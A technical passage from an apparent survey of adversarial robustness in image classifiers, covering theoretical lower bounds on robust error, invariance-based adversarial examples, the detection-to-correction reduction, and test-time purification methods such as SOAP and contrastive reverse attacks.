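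These distances are from a sample, and adding images can only shrink the smallest one. The proof requires separation in $S$, the set of all possible clean inputs, which includes photographs that nobody has collected. Photographs of a cat and a dog in the dark may both be nearly black, with corresponding pixel values differing by at most 16 levels. Strict separation therefore almost certainly fails in $S$, and what matters is how often it fails.

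Yang and colleagues acknowledge that their measurements do not guarantee perfect accuracy on the population. They argue that close pairs must at least be rare, since none turned up between the test and training sets. This is decent evidence about near-duplicates across classes but weaker evidence about $S$, because the nearest dog to a given cat may be a picture in neither set.

Estimates from a sample can also be unstable near the threshold. *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* constructs an example with three classes and a budget of 1, in which the attacker can move two classes to the same point.<br>

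In an example from *Statistical Inference for Adversarial Training* (2026), the attacker can move two classes to the same point but can't quite move the third one there. The lowest possible error is 1/3 however close the third class is to being movable, and it jumps to 2/3 once the attacker can move that class to the point too. A tiny mistake about where the data lie can therefore double the error.

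### Lower bounds on robust error

If some clean inputs of different classes are within twice the budget of each other, even the best classifier must make errors under attack. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, calculate the lowest possible error rate for two classes. Two images conflict if the attacker can turn both into the same input, and a classifier can get at most one of them right. They pair off as many conflicting images as possible, one from each class, without using any image twice. With $k$ images per class and $m$ such pairs, the lowest possible error rate is $m/2k$. For example, if there are 400 such pairs among 2,000 images per class, every classifier has a robust error of at least 10%, and some classifier achieves exactly that.

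Bhagoji and colleagues ran this calculation on 2,000 training images from each of two classes. For CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bound stayed at zero up to a budget of about 0.2, more than six times the usual 8/255. At that budget, conflicting images are about 0.4 apart. Yang and colleagues used all ten classes and the whole training set, and found a pair only 0.212 apart. The choice of classes may explain part of the difference, but we would also expect such a difference if gaps shrink as samples grow.

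With more than two classes, the attacker may be able to move three or more images to the same point. Dai, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification...*, therefore list every group of images from different classes whose norm balls share a point. A classifier's probabilities at that point sum to at most one, so its chances of classifying each image in the group correctly under attack also sum to at most one. A linear program then finds the highest average accuracy within these limits. For three equally likely images, one per class, the best accuracy is 1/2 if every pair of balls overlaps but no point lies in all three, and 1/3 if all three share a point.

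On the CIFAR-10 training set, the lowest possible error was zero at $\ell_2$ budgets of 1.0 and 2.0, but the best networks with provable guarantees had errors of 60% and 80% respectively. In a smaller test with planes, birds and ships, adversarial training did not reduce the error much below 60% at a budget where the optimum was near zero. Conflicts between training images therefore explain very little of why existing defences fail.

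These bounds are less informative about new images, because a classifier that memorised the training set could reach them. In the population, even a clean image may have an uncertain label, as when a blurred animal could be a cat or a dog, and separation between classes does not help in such cases. *Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) proves that the robust error is then at least $K/(K-1)$ times the Bayes error, where $K$ is the number of classes and the Bayes error is the lowest error any classifier can have on clean inputs. With ten classes and a Bayes error of 4.5%, the robust error is at least 5%. *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions* (2025) gives bounds for losses other than the error rate.

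### Perturbations that change what people see

An attacker can also produce images that are in no dataset but that people can still label. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann et al., 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, in which a perturbation within the budget changes the label people give but not the model's. In one case, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, and the model still returns 3. A defender who receives this image cannot recover the original label, because the image could be an altered 3 or an unaltered 5.

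To make such images automatically, Tramèr and colleagues took an MNIST test digit and searched for the closest match among training digits of other classes, which they shifted and rotated slightly. They then moved the test digit towards the match as far as the budget allowed. One of the researchers also made examples by hand in an image editor. Forty people labelled the results, mixed with ordinary digits. An attack succeeded if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

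With an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 0.3, 21% of the automatic examples and 26% of the handmade ones succeeded. With a budget of 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%. An automatic attack that changed about 26 pixels by any amount succeeded 55% of the time. For comparison, all the human labelers agreed on 98 out of 100 unaltered digits.

Tramèr and colleagues then tested a network with a mathematical guarantee of at least 87% robust accuracy at a budget of 0.4. It returned the original label for 96% of the automatic examples, but its labels matched people's on only 63% of them and on 12% of the handmade ones. The guarantee is valid, but it applies to the label of the clean digit, and people now see a different digit.

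This result and the separation of 0.737 that Yang and colleagues measured on MNIST can both be right, because they concern different sets of images. MNIST digits are centred and straightened, and Tramèr and colleagues suggest that even an infinitely large MNIST might not contain their altered digits. The classes may well be far apart if $S$ holds only what the MNIST collection process could produce, but they are not if $S$ holds everything that people would recognise as a digit. A defender has to decide which of these sets counts as clean data before applying the separation argument.

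Budgets of 0.3 and 0.4 are also about ten times the usual budget for colour photographs. For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best evidence comes from Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*. Their adversarially trained network classified 73.71% of the 10,000 test images correctly under AutoAttack. Three team members and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 attacked images that the network got wrong, and the three people then labelled the clean versions.

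The human raters averaged about 64% accuracy on the attacked images. If they got all of the other 7,371 images right, their accuracy on the full attacked test set would be 90.46%. Bartoldson and colleagues classed 727 of the images as invalid because fewer than two of the four raters gave the original label and no confident rater did. On 39% of these, most raters chose the same wrong label as the network.

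The 90% figure is rough because it comes from three raters connected to the study and assumes perfect scores on images they never saw. The raters also mislabelled more than a tenth of the clean versions, so the attack did not cause all their errors. However, an attack designed to fool people rather than the network might have confused them more. Bartoldson and colleagues also note earlier findings that people misread attacked images more often when the target network is robust. Purifiers usually protect ordinary networks, so attacks on those networks may leave fewer images ambiguous.

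Even so, 1,902 of the network's 2,629 errors were on images that still counted as valid. Label ambiguity prevents perfect robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, but most of the network's errors have some other cause.

Newer but informal evidence comes from CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) describes a lecture at the Swiss university EPFL where the audience classified images attacked within the 8/255 budget, choosing from a short list of classes. Like the model, they mistook an altered house for a road and an altered sea for a mountain. The note doesn't give the number of participants, and a short list makes the attacker's label easier to pick.

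### From detecting an attack to correcting it

Even where the label is recoverable in principle, the nearest-class rule requires a description of $S$ that nobody has. A reliable detector could replace that description. Tramèr considers detectors that either label an input or reject it. Such a detector is robust on a clean input $x$ at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels $x$ correctly and, for every input within $\varepsilon$ of $x$, either rejects it or gives it the correct label. Tramèr proves that anyone with such a detector can build a classifier that withstands perturbations of size up to $\varepsilon/2$.

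1. Run the detector on the received input. If it returns a label, output that label.
2. If it rejects the input, search all inputs within $\varepsilon/2$ of the received one for an input that the detector accepts, and output that input's label.
3. If there is no such input, guess.

Suppose that the detector is robust on $x$ and the attacker has moved $x$ by at most $\varepsilon/2$. If the detector accepts the received input, its label is correct. If not, the search must succeed, because $x$ itself is within range and the detector accepts it. The search may find some other input $x'$ instead, but then

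$$\|x - x'\| \le \|x - x_{\text{adv}}\| + \|x_{\text{adv}} - x'\| \le \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon,$$

and the detector never gives a wrong label within $\varepsilon$ of $x$. The attack budget has to be half the detector's range because the search may add as much distance again. Codes have the same property: 000 and 111 let a receiver detect two flipped bits but correct only one.

Step 2 is in effect a purifier with a purification budget of $\varepsilon/2$. It replaces the received input with one that passes as clean, and it recovers the correct label without finding $x$. However, the search is too large to run exhaustively. For a CIFAR-10 image with a search radius of 4/255, each colour value typically has nine permitted levels, which gives up to $9^{3072}$ inputs to check. A gradient method could search faster, but when the detector is a neural network, the method may miss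 an acceptable input even when one exists. The proof relies on a search that never misses, so it shows that a robust classifier can be built in principle but does not provide a practical one.

Tramèr uses the result mainly to check whether claims about detectors are plausible. One CIFAR-10 detector's reported results implied 75% robust accuracy at an $\ell_2$ distance of 2.9. By the theorem, this would give a slow classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best known classifier reached 30%. The reported results for 12 of 14 published detectors implied a classifier better than any known at the time. These detectors had probably faced only weak attacks. Most of the papers had not tried adaptive attacks, and later attacks broke many of the detectors. Slow classifiers may be as good as the results imply, but Tramèr knew of no way to turn extra computation into robustness without more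 data.

The reduction also works in reverse. A classifier that is robust at $\varepsilon/2$ can be turned into a detector that is robust at $\varepsilon$ by rejecting any input that has a differently labelled input within $\varepsilon/2$. Results with mathematical guarantees fit this closely. On CIFAR-10, the best certified classifier reached 39% at 4/255, and a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255.

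*Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026) compares how an input's neighbours are arranged in two different representations. It proves that attacks create a mismatch between the two arrangements, which a simple threshold can detect with a bounded error rate. If such a guarantee covered every perturbation in the norm ball, Tramèr's theorem would imply a guarantee for correction at half the distance, though the correction would again require an impractical search.

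Even with unlimited computation, the detector or classifier would still have to be learned from data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) constructs a family of two-class problems where this is hard. Each input has some features whose signs a small perturbation cannot flip, and the label is an arbitrary function of those signs. One further feature reveals the label directly, but the attacker can overwrite it. A classifier that relies on this feature gets 100% clean accuracy. For every problem in the family, some classifier also has 100% robust accuracy, so the label can be recovered after the attack. But unless the training set is exponentially large, every learning algorithm averages below 51% robust accuracy across the family.

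## From exact recovery to a label-free loss minimised in a norm ball

Most practical purifiers run a short optimisation on the received image instead of searching for the nearest class. Shi and colleagues derive their method, self-supervised online adversarial purification (SOAP), from the goal of recovering $x$, and they set out the steps more explicitly than most. Their derivation weakens that goal twice.

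### Aiming for the label instead of the pixels

The derivation starts by asking for a purified input as close to $x$ as possible. Because several clean inputs can lead to the same $x_{\text{adv}}$, Shi and colleagues replace this with

$$\min_{\pi} L(f(x_{\text{pfy}}), y) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_{\text{pfy}} - x_{\text{adv}}\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{adv}}, \quad x_{\text{pfy}} = \pi(x_{\text{adv}}),$$

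where $\pi$ is the purifier and $L$ is the cross-entropy loss. They now accept any input in the ball around $x_{\text{adv}}$ that the classifier confidently puts in the true class.

The clean input $x$ lies in this ball, so the best answer has a loss no higher than that of $x$. If the classifier gives the true class a probability above one half on $x$, it also does so on the best answer. Solving the problem would therefore give the correct label for every such image.

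The relaxed problem does not favour answers close to $x$. At the usual budget of 8/255, the received image differs from the clean image by at most 8 levels per value, but the answer may differ from the clean image by up to 16. The answer also need not be a clean input, so it may lie outside the candidate set.

The loss also depends on the network that the attacker fooled, so a low loss means only that this network puts the image in the true class, not that a person would.

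### The problem has a solution for the wrong label too

With the true label, the relaxed problem is easy, because PGD can solve it approximately by stepping down the loss instead of up. *Unadversarial Examples* (Salman, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) starts from nearly the same minimisation, but uses it to make objects, such as a drone's landing pad, easier for vision systems to recognise. It notes that someone who controlled every pixel could simply write the label into the image.

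Their own method changes only part of the image. They optimise a small patch for each class and paste it at random positions on photographs of that class. A patch one-twentieth the size of the photograph raised an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 26.3%. Because the patch is the same for every photograph in the class, it can lower the true-label loss without restoring anything that a particular photograph has lost.

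The same optimisation also works with a false label, and it is then a targeted attack, an attack that aims for a class of the attacker's choice. A linear classifier shows this exactly. Suppose it has 1,000 weights, each 0.1 or −0.1, and gives the image a score $s$. A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog", and the probability of "cat" is $1/(1+e^{-s})$. The formula of Goodfellow and colleagues for the largest possible shift is exact for such a model. With a budget of 0.03, it gives

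$$0.03 \times 0.1 \times 1000 = 3.0$$

in either direction, provided no value hits 0 or 1.

Now suppose the defender receives an image with a score of −1.0 and solves the relaxed problem once with each label.

| Label supplied | Score after the change | Probability of that label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 |
| Dog | −4.0 | 0.98 | 0.02 |

Both attempts succeed. The image may be a cat whose score an attacker lowered from 2.0, or a dog that nobody touched, and the low losses don't help the defender decide which. Each attempt only returns the label that the defender put in. The same is true of any image with a score between −3.0 and 3.0.

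The relaxed problem minimises over the purifier $\pi$. If $\pi$ receives only $x_{\text{adv}}$, it must return the same output whether that image is an attacked cat or an untouched dog, so one of the two gets the wrong label. Giving $\pi$ the true label $y$ as well would let it get both right, but a defender who already knows $y$ doesn't need a purifier.

Solving the problem with the true label does not reliably recover the pixels either. If the attacker moved all 1,000 values by the full 0.03 to lower the score, supplying the label "cat" happens to reverse the attack exactly. But suppose the clean cat had a score of 1.0 and the attacker changed only 400 values by 0.03, lowering the score to −0.2. The solution with the lowest loss moves all 1,000 values and reaches a score of 2.8. It restores the 400 values that the attacker changed, but it also changes the other 600, which were already correct.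 Its loss is 0.06, compared with 0.31 for the clean image $x$, so the minimisation does not return $x$. Something similar probably happened in Gong and colleagues' reversed attack.

### Doing without the label and the attack budget

At test time the defender has neither $y$ nor $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$. Shi and colleagues therefore change the problem again, to

$$\min_{\pi} L_{\text{aux}}(x_{\text{pfy}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_{\text{pfy}} - x_{\text{adv}}\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}, \quad x_{\text{pfy}} = \pi(x_{\text{adv}}).$$

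Here $L_{\text{aux}}$ is a surrogate loss from an auxiliary task whose correct answers come from the image itself, such as identifying its orientation. This assumes that perturbations that disrupt classification also disrupt the auxiliary task. The defender chooses the purification budget, which replaces the unknown attack budget.

This second change removes the link to the correct label. The clean input $x$ is certain to lie in the ball only if $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ is at least $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$. Even then, the minimiser is only guaranteed an auxiliary loss no higher than that of $x$, and its classification loss could be anything. But because the objective no longer contains a label, a correct prediction after purification does not simply repeat a label the defender supplied.

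Li and colleagues start from the same first relaxation but handle the missing label differently, by using labels during training, when they are available. They train a denoiser on clean and attacked images so that the classifier assigns the denoised images to their true classes. The denoiser needs no label at test time. But it has learned from particular attacks, and Li and colleagues warn that it can overfit to strong ones, so they add noisy copies of clean images to the training set.

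A simpler idea uses the classifier's own prediction as the label. In *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries*, Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues (2021) put a layer in front of the classifier that takes two gradient steps to lower the loss for the predicted class. In the linear example, the classifier predicts "dog" for the received image, so the layer moves the score from −1.0 towards −4.0. If the image was a cat, the classifier is still wrong, and its confidence has risen from 73% to as much as 98%.

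Alfarra and colleagues mainly want to make successful perturbations harder to find. Their layer moves inputs away from the decision boundary before the classifier labels them. They prove, under smoothness and other assumptions, that SimBA, an attack that only queries the model, then needs more queries. However, Croce and colleagues point out that raising confidence in a prediction does not change the prediction, so the layer leaves the decision boundary where it was. When they tested the layer with RayS, an attack that uses only predicted labels, not confidence scores, accuracy was 66.6% with and without the layer.

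The predicted label is also a poor substitute because, on attacked images, it is often wrong even when the classifier is confident. Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, measured the entropy of predictions, which is low when the classifier puts nearly all the probability on one class. Low-entropy predictions had a low error rate on clean images, but on images attacked with PGD the error rate stayed high even when entropy was very low.

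### Training one network for two tasks

For a surrogate loss to be of any use, the auxiliary task and the classification have to depend on the same features of the image. SOAP therefore splits the classifier into an encoder $e$, which turns the image into an internal representation, and a classification head $c$, which turns the representation into class scores, so that $f(x) = c(e(x))$. A second head, $h$, performs the auxiliary task from the same representation. Training minimises the sum

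$$L(c(e(x)), y) + \lambda L_{\text{aux}}(x)$$

over the training set, where the number $\lambda$ sets the weight of the auxiliary task. Shi and colleagues used weights of 100 for reconstruction, 0.5 for rotation prediction and 1 for label consistency.

Training uses labels but no adversarial examples, so it takes much less computation than adversarial training with PGD, which runs a multi-step attack on every batch of images. Shi and colleagues add random noise to the training images, with a standard deviation of 0.5 on MNIST and 0.1 on CIFAR-10. The noise trains the network to handle whatever the purifier fails to remove and any changes the purifier introduces.

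*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2019) had already used a network with a shared encoder and two heads, with rotation prediction as the auxiliary task. The method was designed for test images that differ in kind from the training images. For each test image, it updates the encoder's parameters to lower the auxiliary loss, whereas SOAP keeps the parameters fixed and changes the pixels.

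### The purification loop

Shi and colleagues modelled the purifier on PGD and present the two algorithms side by side. The last row gives the settings for CIFAR-10.

| | PGD attack | SOAP purifier |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | clean input $x$ | received input $x_{\text{adv}}$ |
| Loss | classification loss, with the true label | auxiliary loss, without a label |
| Update | $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L$ | $\delta \leftarrow \delta - \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla L_{\text{aux}}$ |
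| Limit on each entry of $\delta$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{adv}}$ | $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ |
| Clipping | to values from 0 to 1 | to values from 0 to 1 |
| Steps | 20 steps of 2/255 | 5 steps of 4/255 |

The minus sign makes the update lower the auxiliary loss. Equation 5 in the paper has a plus sign instead, so a purifier implemented from that equation alone would raise the loss. The plus must be a misprint, since the accompanying text describes gradient descent and Algorithm 2 has a minus.

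Suppose a received colour value is 100, the purification budget is 8 levels and the gradient of the auxiliary loss stays positive. The value drops to 96 and then to 92, and the budget keeps it there for the remaining three steps. If the gradient instead changes sign after the first step, the second step returns the value to 100.

The purifier, which Shi and colleagues call the inverse of PGD, starts from a different image than the attacker did and follows the gradient of a different loss, so it does not retrace the attacker's steps. It may further raise a pixel value that the attacker raised if doing so makes the auxiliary task easier.

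The purifier takes a few large steps because, in Shi and colleagues' experiments, small steps or too many of them could leave it stuck in a local minimum close to the perturbed image. Large steps make it harder to land on a very clean image, and the noise in training helps with this problem.

SOAP also chooses $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ separately for each image by running the loop with a range of values, which adds computation. For label consistency, Croce and colleagues count 110 forward and backward passes before the final classification (five steps for each of eleven values of $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$, on two copies of the image). They measured an inference time 518 times that of the plain classifier, although Shi and colleagues had described the extra computation as "practically negligible per sample".

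### Three auxiliary losses

An auxiliary task can serve for purification only if adversarial perturbations affect it, its loss has a gradient with respect to every pixel, and it is quick to compute. Shi and colleagues tried three tasks, and none suited all the datasets.

In data reconstruction, $h$ is a decoder that rebuilds the image from its representation. The loss is the squared distance between the image and its reconstruction,

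$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \|x - h(e(x + \eta))\|_2^2,$$

where $\eta$ is random noise that Shi and colleagues add in training and leave out at test time. The purifier changes the image until the decoder can reproduce it well, and the classifier then labels the changed image. MagNet, by contrast, passes the autoencoder's output to the classifier. Reconstruction worked for MNIST digits, but autoencoders have trouble reproducing realistic pictures, so Shi and colleagues did not use it on CIFAR-10. Hoang, Krumscheid and colleagues (2026), in *PurSAMERE*, likewise say that this version of SOAP does not generalise well to such datasets.

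In rotation prediction, the network receives four copies of the image, turned by 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, and $h$ has to tell which copy is which. With $x_\omega$ for the copy turned by angle $\omega$ and $h(\cdot)_\omega$ for the probability that $h$ gives to that angle, the loss is

$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = -\sum_{\omega} \log h(e(x_\omega))_\omega.$$

For the purification loop, Shi and colleagues replace cross-entropy with the squared error between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, because cross-entropy led to purification budgets that were too small. The purifier therefore lowers a slightly different loss from the one used to train the network.

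Rotation prediction suits photographs, which usually have a clear top and bottom, but not MNIST, where a 0, 1 or 8 can look the same upside down and a 6 turned by 180° looks like a 9. If an 8 is identical to its upside-down copy, $h$ must give the same probabilities for both. The probabilities of 0° and 180° sum to at most 1, so the two copies together add at least $2\log 2 \approx 1.39$ to the loss. A purifier could lower their loss below this only by making the 8 lopsided.

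Label consistency compares the class scores of two altered versions of the same image, $a_1(x)$ and $a_2(x)$:

$$L_{\text{aux}}(x) = \|c(e(a_1(x))) - c(e(a_2(x)))\|_2^2.$$

Label consistency needs no second head because it uses the classification head. In training, random flips, crops and noise produce the two versions of each image. At test time, one version is the received image, left unaltered so that the gradient reaches every pixel, and the other is a copy with a fixed flip and crop. A flipped photograph of a cat still shows a cat, but a mirrored 3 is not an ordinary digit, so Shi and colleagues used label consistency only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The loss depends only on how closely the classifier's scores for the two versions agree, so it is zero even if both versions get the same wrong scores.

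### Later label-free losses

Ma and colleagues describe joint training followed by minimisation within $\varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}$ as the general recipe for this kind of defence, and add the entropy of the classifier's predictions to the loss. Classifiers tend to give attacked images wrong labels with high confidence, so the method first lowers the auxiliary loss while raising the entropy to reduce that confidence. It then lowers the entropy so that the classifier becomes confident in one class.

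In the linear example, the first stage would move the score from −1.0 towards 0, where "cat" and "dog" are equally likely. From there, entropy falls equally in both directions, so the entropy terms can't identify the correct class, and the auxiliary loss has to determine which way the score moves.

Two methods for CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them to text descriptions, do without an auxiliary task. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) looks for the change that moves the image's representation as far as possible from where it was on arrival:

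$$\max_{\delta} \|e(x_{\text{adv}} + \delta) - e(x_{\text{adv}})\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\| \le \varepsilon_{\text{pfy}}.$$

It reports a significant gain in robustness with a budget of 4/255. *When CLIP Sees More, It Fights Back Harder* (2026) builds on this method and explains it as steering the image away from a potentially corrupted representation. This makes sense if an attack has corrupted the representation, but on a clean image the same objective moves a good representation away from where it should be. The objective doesn't specify where the representation should end up in either case.

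Hoang and colleagues give $x_{\text{pfy}} \approx x$ as the objective of purification, but they too minimise a different quantity, the error a denoising model makes when it restores an image after random noise is added, averaged over many draws of the noise. They search for this image within an $\ell_2$ ball around the received image. They also require the error to stay low when the image changes slightly, because errors in the denoising model can create narrow false minima.

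### What SOAP originally reported

Shi and colleagues tested SOAP on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, using two network sizes for each dataset. For CIFAR-10, the one-step attack and PGD had an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 8/255, and the Carlini–Wagner attack had an $\ell_2$ budget of 2. These are the accuracies for the smaller CIFAR-10 network, a ResNet-18.

| Defence | Clean | One-step attack | PGD, 20 steps | Carlini–Wagner |
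|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.54% | 15.42% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial training with PGD | 74.23% | 47.43% | 42.11% | 3.14% |
| PixelDefend | 79.00% | 39.85% | 29.89% | 76.47% |
| SOAP, rotation prediction | 71.97% | 35.80% | 38.53% | 68.22% |
| SOAP, label consistency, no purification step | 86.36% | 22.81% | 0.15% | 0.00% |
| SOAP, label consistency | 84.07% | 51.02% | 51.42% | 73.95% |

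With label consistency, SOAP was about nine percentage points more accurate than adversarial training under PGD and ten points more accurate on clean images. Joint training alone gave almost no protection against PGD, so nearly all of SOAP's 51.42% accuracy under attack came from the purification step, which lowered clean accuracy by 2.3 points.

The even higher accuracy under the Carlini–Wagner attack is weaker evidence of robustness than it seems. That attack looks for the smallest perturbation that causes an error, so the image typically ends up just past the decision boundary, and a small change is enough to bring it back. PGD, by contrast, keeps raising the loss after the label has changed.

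The larger network, a Wide-ResNet-28, reached 53.58% accuracy under PGD with label consistency, compared with 41.50% for adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, the corresponding figures were 37.53% and 21.34%, but there purification lowered clean accuracy from 74.04% to 61.01%.

With reconstruction on MNIST, at a budget of 0.3, whether SOAP outperformed adversarial training depended on the network. With a small fully connected network, SOAP reached 61.88% accuracy under PGD, compared with 57.07% for adversarial training and 84.10% for Defense-GAN. With a convolutional network, SOAP reached 84.92% and adversarial training 93.22%. Shi and colleagues suggest that adversarial training needs a large network to learn a complicated decision boundary, while SOAP does not.

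All these attacks targeted the classifier, not the purifier, so they were oblivious, although Shi and colleagues call them white-box. The team also tried attacks that accounted for the auxiliary loss but found none stronger.

The table also contains a warning sign, because accuracy was slightly lower under the one-step attack than under 20 steps of PGD. A multi-step attack with the same budget should do at least as much damage. Croce and colleagues noticed this pattern across SOAP's results, and when they attacked the label-consistency ResNet-18 through its purifier, its robust accuracy fell to 3.7%.

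## When lowering a surrogate loss restores the correct label

SOAP's 51% accuracy under PGD and its 3.7% under an attack through the purifier come from the same kind of network. Both figures make sense once one separates the three claims behind a surrogate loss:

1. An attack on the classifier also raises the surrogate loss.
2. Within the purification budget, lowering the surrogate loss lowers the classification loss for the true label.
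3. An attacker who knows the defence cannot fool the classifier and keep the surrogate loss low at the same time.

The purifier needs only the first two against an oblivious attack. The last one matters when the attacker knows about the purifier, and the evidence for it is much weaker.

### Attacks that disturb more than the classifier

Shi and colleagues claim only that a large auxiliary loss "often implies" a large classification loss. In their tests, PGD raised the average auxiliary loss well above its level on clean images, and purification brought the loss back to about that level. SOAP trains one encoder for both tasks, so it isn't surprising that an attack on one affects the other.

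Mao, Chiquier and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision*, found the same effect in existing classifiers that they left unchanged. They trained a small two-layer network on clean images to process the features that the classifier computes just before its class scores. The small network's task is contrastive. It has to give similar outputs for two views of the same image, made by random cropping and colour changes, and different outputs for views of different images. With $z_i$ for the output on view $i$, the loss for two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image is

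$$-\log \frac{\exp(\cos(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_k \exp(\cos(z_i, z_k)/\tau)},$$

where the sum also runs over views of other images and $\tau = 0.2$. Suppose two views have a cosine similarity of 0.9, and the loss compares them with 100 views of other images, all at similarity 0. The loss is then about 0.75. If an attack scatters the two views so that their similarity drops to 0.5, the loss rises to about 2.2.

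Histograms of this loss showed higher values for attacked images than for clean ones, although the attacker had not tried to raise it. This is good evidence for the first claim when the attack is oblivious. But the histograms compare whole distributions, so the loss need not rise for every image.

Other surrogates depend more on the network and the attack. Ma and colleagues' entropy method assumes that classifiers are too confident on attacked images. *Attacking Adversarial Attacks as A Defense* (Wu, Pan and colleagues, 2021) suggests that attacks usually leave a classifier unsure, and its purifier pushes predictions toward higher confidence. Both groups may be right about the networks they studied, but a purifier built on one assumption initially pushes predictions in the wrong direction where the other holds.

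### Reversing an attack with the contrastive loss

Mao and colleagues call their purifier a reverse attack. It adds a little random noise to the received image, then takes 40 gradient steps to lower the contrastive loss, projecting the image back into the ball after each step. The purification budget is twice the attack budget. The purifier makes four views of each image and also needs other images for comparison. Croce and colleagues found that the released code takes the comparison images from the same batch of attacked images, so the result for one image can depend on which others are in its batch.

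The purifier raised accuracy on all four datasets. All the classifiers in this table had adversarial training, and the attack budget was 8/255, or 4/255 for ImageNet.

| Dataset | PGD, no purifier | PGD, purifier | AutoAttack, no purifier | AutoAttack, purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 62.30% | 64.64% | 60.22% | 67.79% |
| CIFAR-100 | 29.87% | 31.21% | 27.59% | 33.16% |
| SVHN | 55.69% | 62.40% | 53.61% | 65.50% |
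| ImageNet | 28.52% | 31.32% | not reported | not reported |

A CIFAR-10 network without adversarial training went from 0% to 34.4%.

The gains under AutoAttack look larger than they are. Croce and colleagues point out that AutoAttack returns the original image by default when it fails to find an adversarial example. The purifier then receives a clean image and is unlikely to cause a misclassification. PGD returns a perturbed image even when the attack fails, and that image may be so close to the decision boundary that the purifier pushes it across. The PGD columns are therefore the better guide, and on CIFAR-10 they show a gain of 2.3 points.

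### Whether a lower surrogate loss means a lower classification loss

For a small step, the second claim comes down to the directions of two gradients. Let $g_s$ be the gradient of the surrogate loss with respect to the pixels, and $g_c$ the gradient of the classification loss for the true label. A purifier that takes a signed step of size $\alpha$ changes the classification loss by about

$$-\alpha\, g_c \cdot \text{sign}(g_s).$$

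The step helps only if the dot product of $g_s$ and $g_c$ is positive. With $g_s = (1, 2)$, it helps when $g_c = (3, -1)$ and hurts when $g_c = (1, -3)$. The defender can't check which case applies, because computing $g_c$ requires the true label.

The gains against oblivious attacks show that the gradients agree often enough to be useful, though some of the gain may come from moving the image in any direction. Wu and colleagues found that adding random noise to attacked images cut DeepFool's success rate from 41.85% to 34.52% on one adversarially trained network, but helped much less against PGD. Mao and colleagues found that their reverse attack gave a better trade-off between clean and robust accuracy than random noise did, so the contrastive gradient does carry some information about the true class.

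SOAP's results show how often the lowest surrogate loss is the wrong choice. The method purifies each image with several budgets and keeps the result with the lowest auxiliary loss, which serves as the surrogate. Shi and colleagues also reported the accuracy SOAP would reach if the budget were chosen using the true label. Accuracy would rise from 51.42% to 62.29% for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 with label consistency under PGD, and from 74.61% to 98.44% for the convolutional MNIST network under the Carlini–Wagner attack. So for nearly a quarter of those MNIST digits, at least one budget produced a correctly classified image, but the image with the lowest auxiliary loss was misclassified.

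Using the label to pick also gives several chances to be right by luck. On clean CIFAR-10 images, it reached 94.06% accuracy, compared with 86.36% for the same network without purification. These extra chances also explain some of the gap under attack, but there would be no gap if the second claim held exactly.

A low surrogate loss does not identify the clean input either. Clean photographs of cats and dogs both have low contrastive loss, so the loss alone doesn't determine which class the purifier should move the input towards. Mao and colleagues measured the distance between the classifier's features for the attacked image and those for the clean image, before and after the reverse attack, in cases where it restored the clean image's class. The distance fell by about 10% on average. The features therefore remained far from those of the clean image, and the label changed back because they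 crossed a decision boundary.

### An information-theoretic argument

Mao and colleagues also offer a theorem to support the second claim. In it, the surrogate task has its own label, $Y^{(s)}$, which the attack corrupts and the purifier restores. They argue that an ordinary classifier predicts the class $Y$ from the attacked image $X_{\text{adv}}$ and the corrupted surrogate label, while a purified system in effect predicts $Y$ from $X_{\text{adv}}$ and the correct surrogate label.

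The theorem assumes that $I(Y; Y^{(s)} \mid X_{\text{adv}}) > 0$. This conditional mutual information measures how much the surrogate label reveals about the class to someone who already has the attacked image. The proof then uses Fano's inequality, which limits how accurate any prediction can be when some uncertainty about the answer remains. With $K$ classes and an error rate $q$,

$$H(Y \mid X_{\text{adv}}) \le H_2(q) + q \log_2 (K-1),$$

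where the left side is the remaining uncertainty in bits and $H_2(q) = -q\log_2 q - (1-q)\log_2(1-q)$. The right side grows with $q$ as long as the classifier does better than chance, so more uncertainty forces a higher error rate. With ten classes and one bit of uncertainty, no classifier can be right more than about 86% of the time. If the surrogate label removes half a bit, the limit rises to about 94%.

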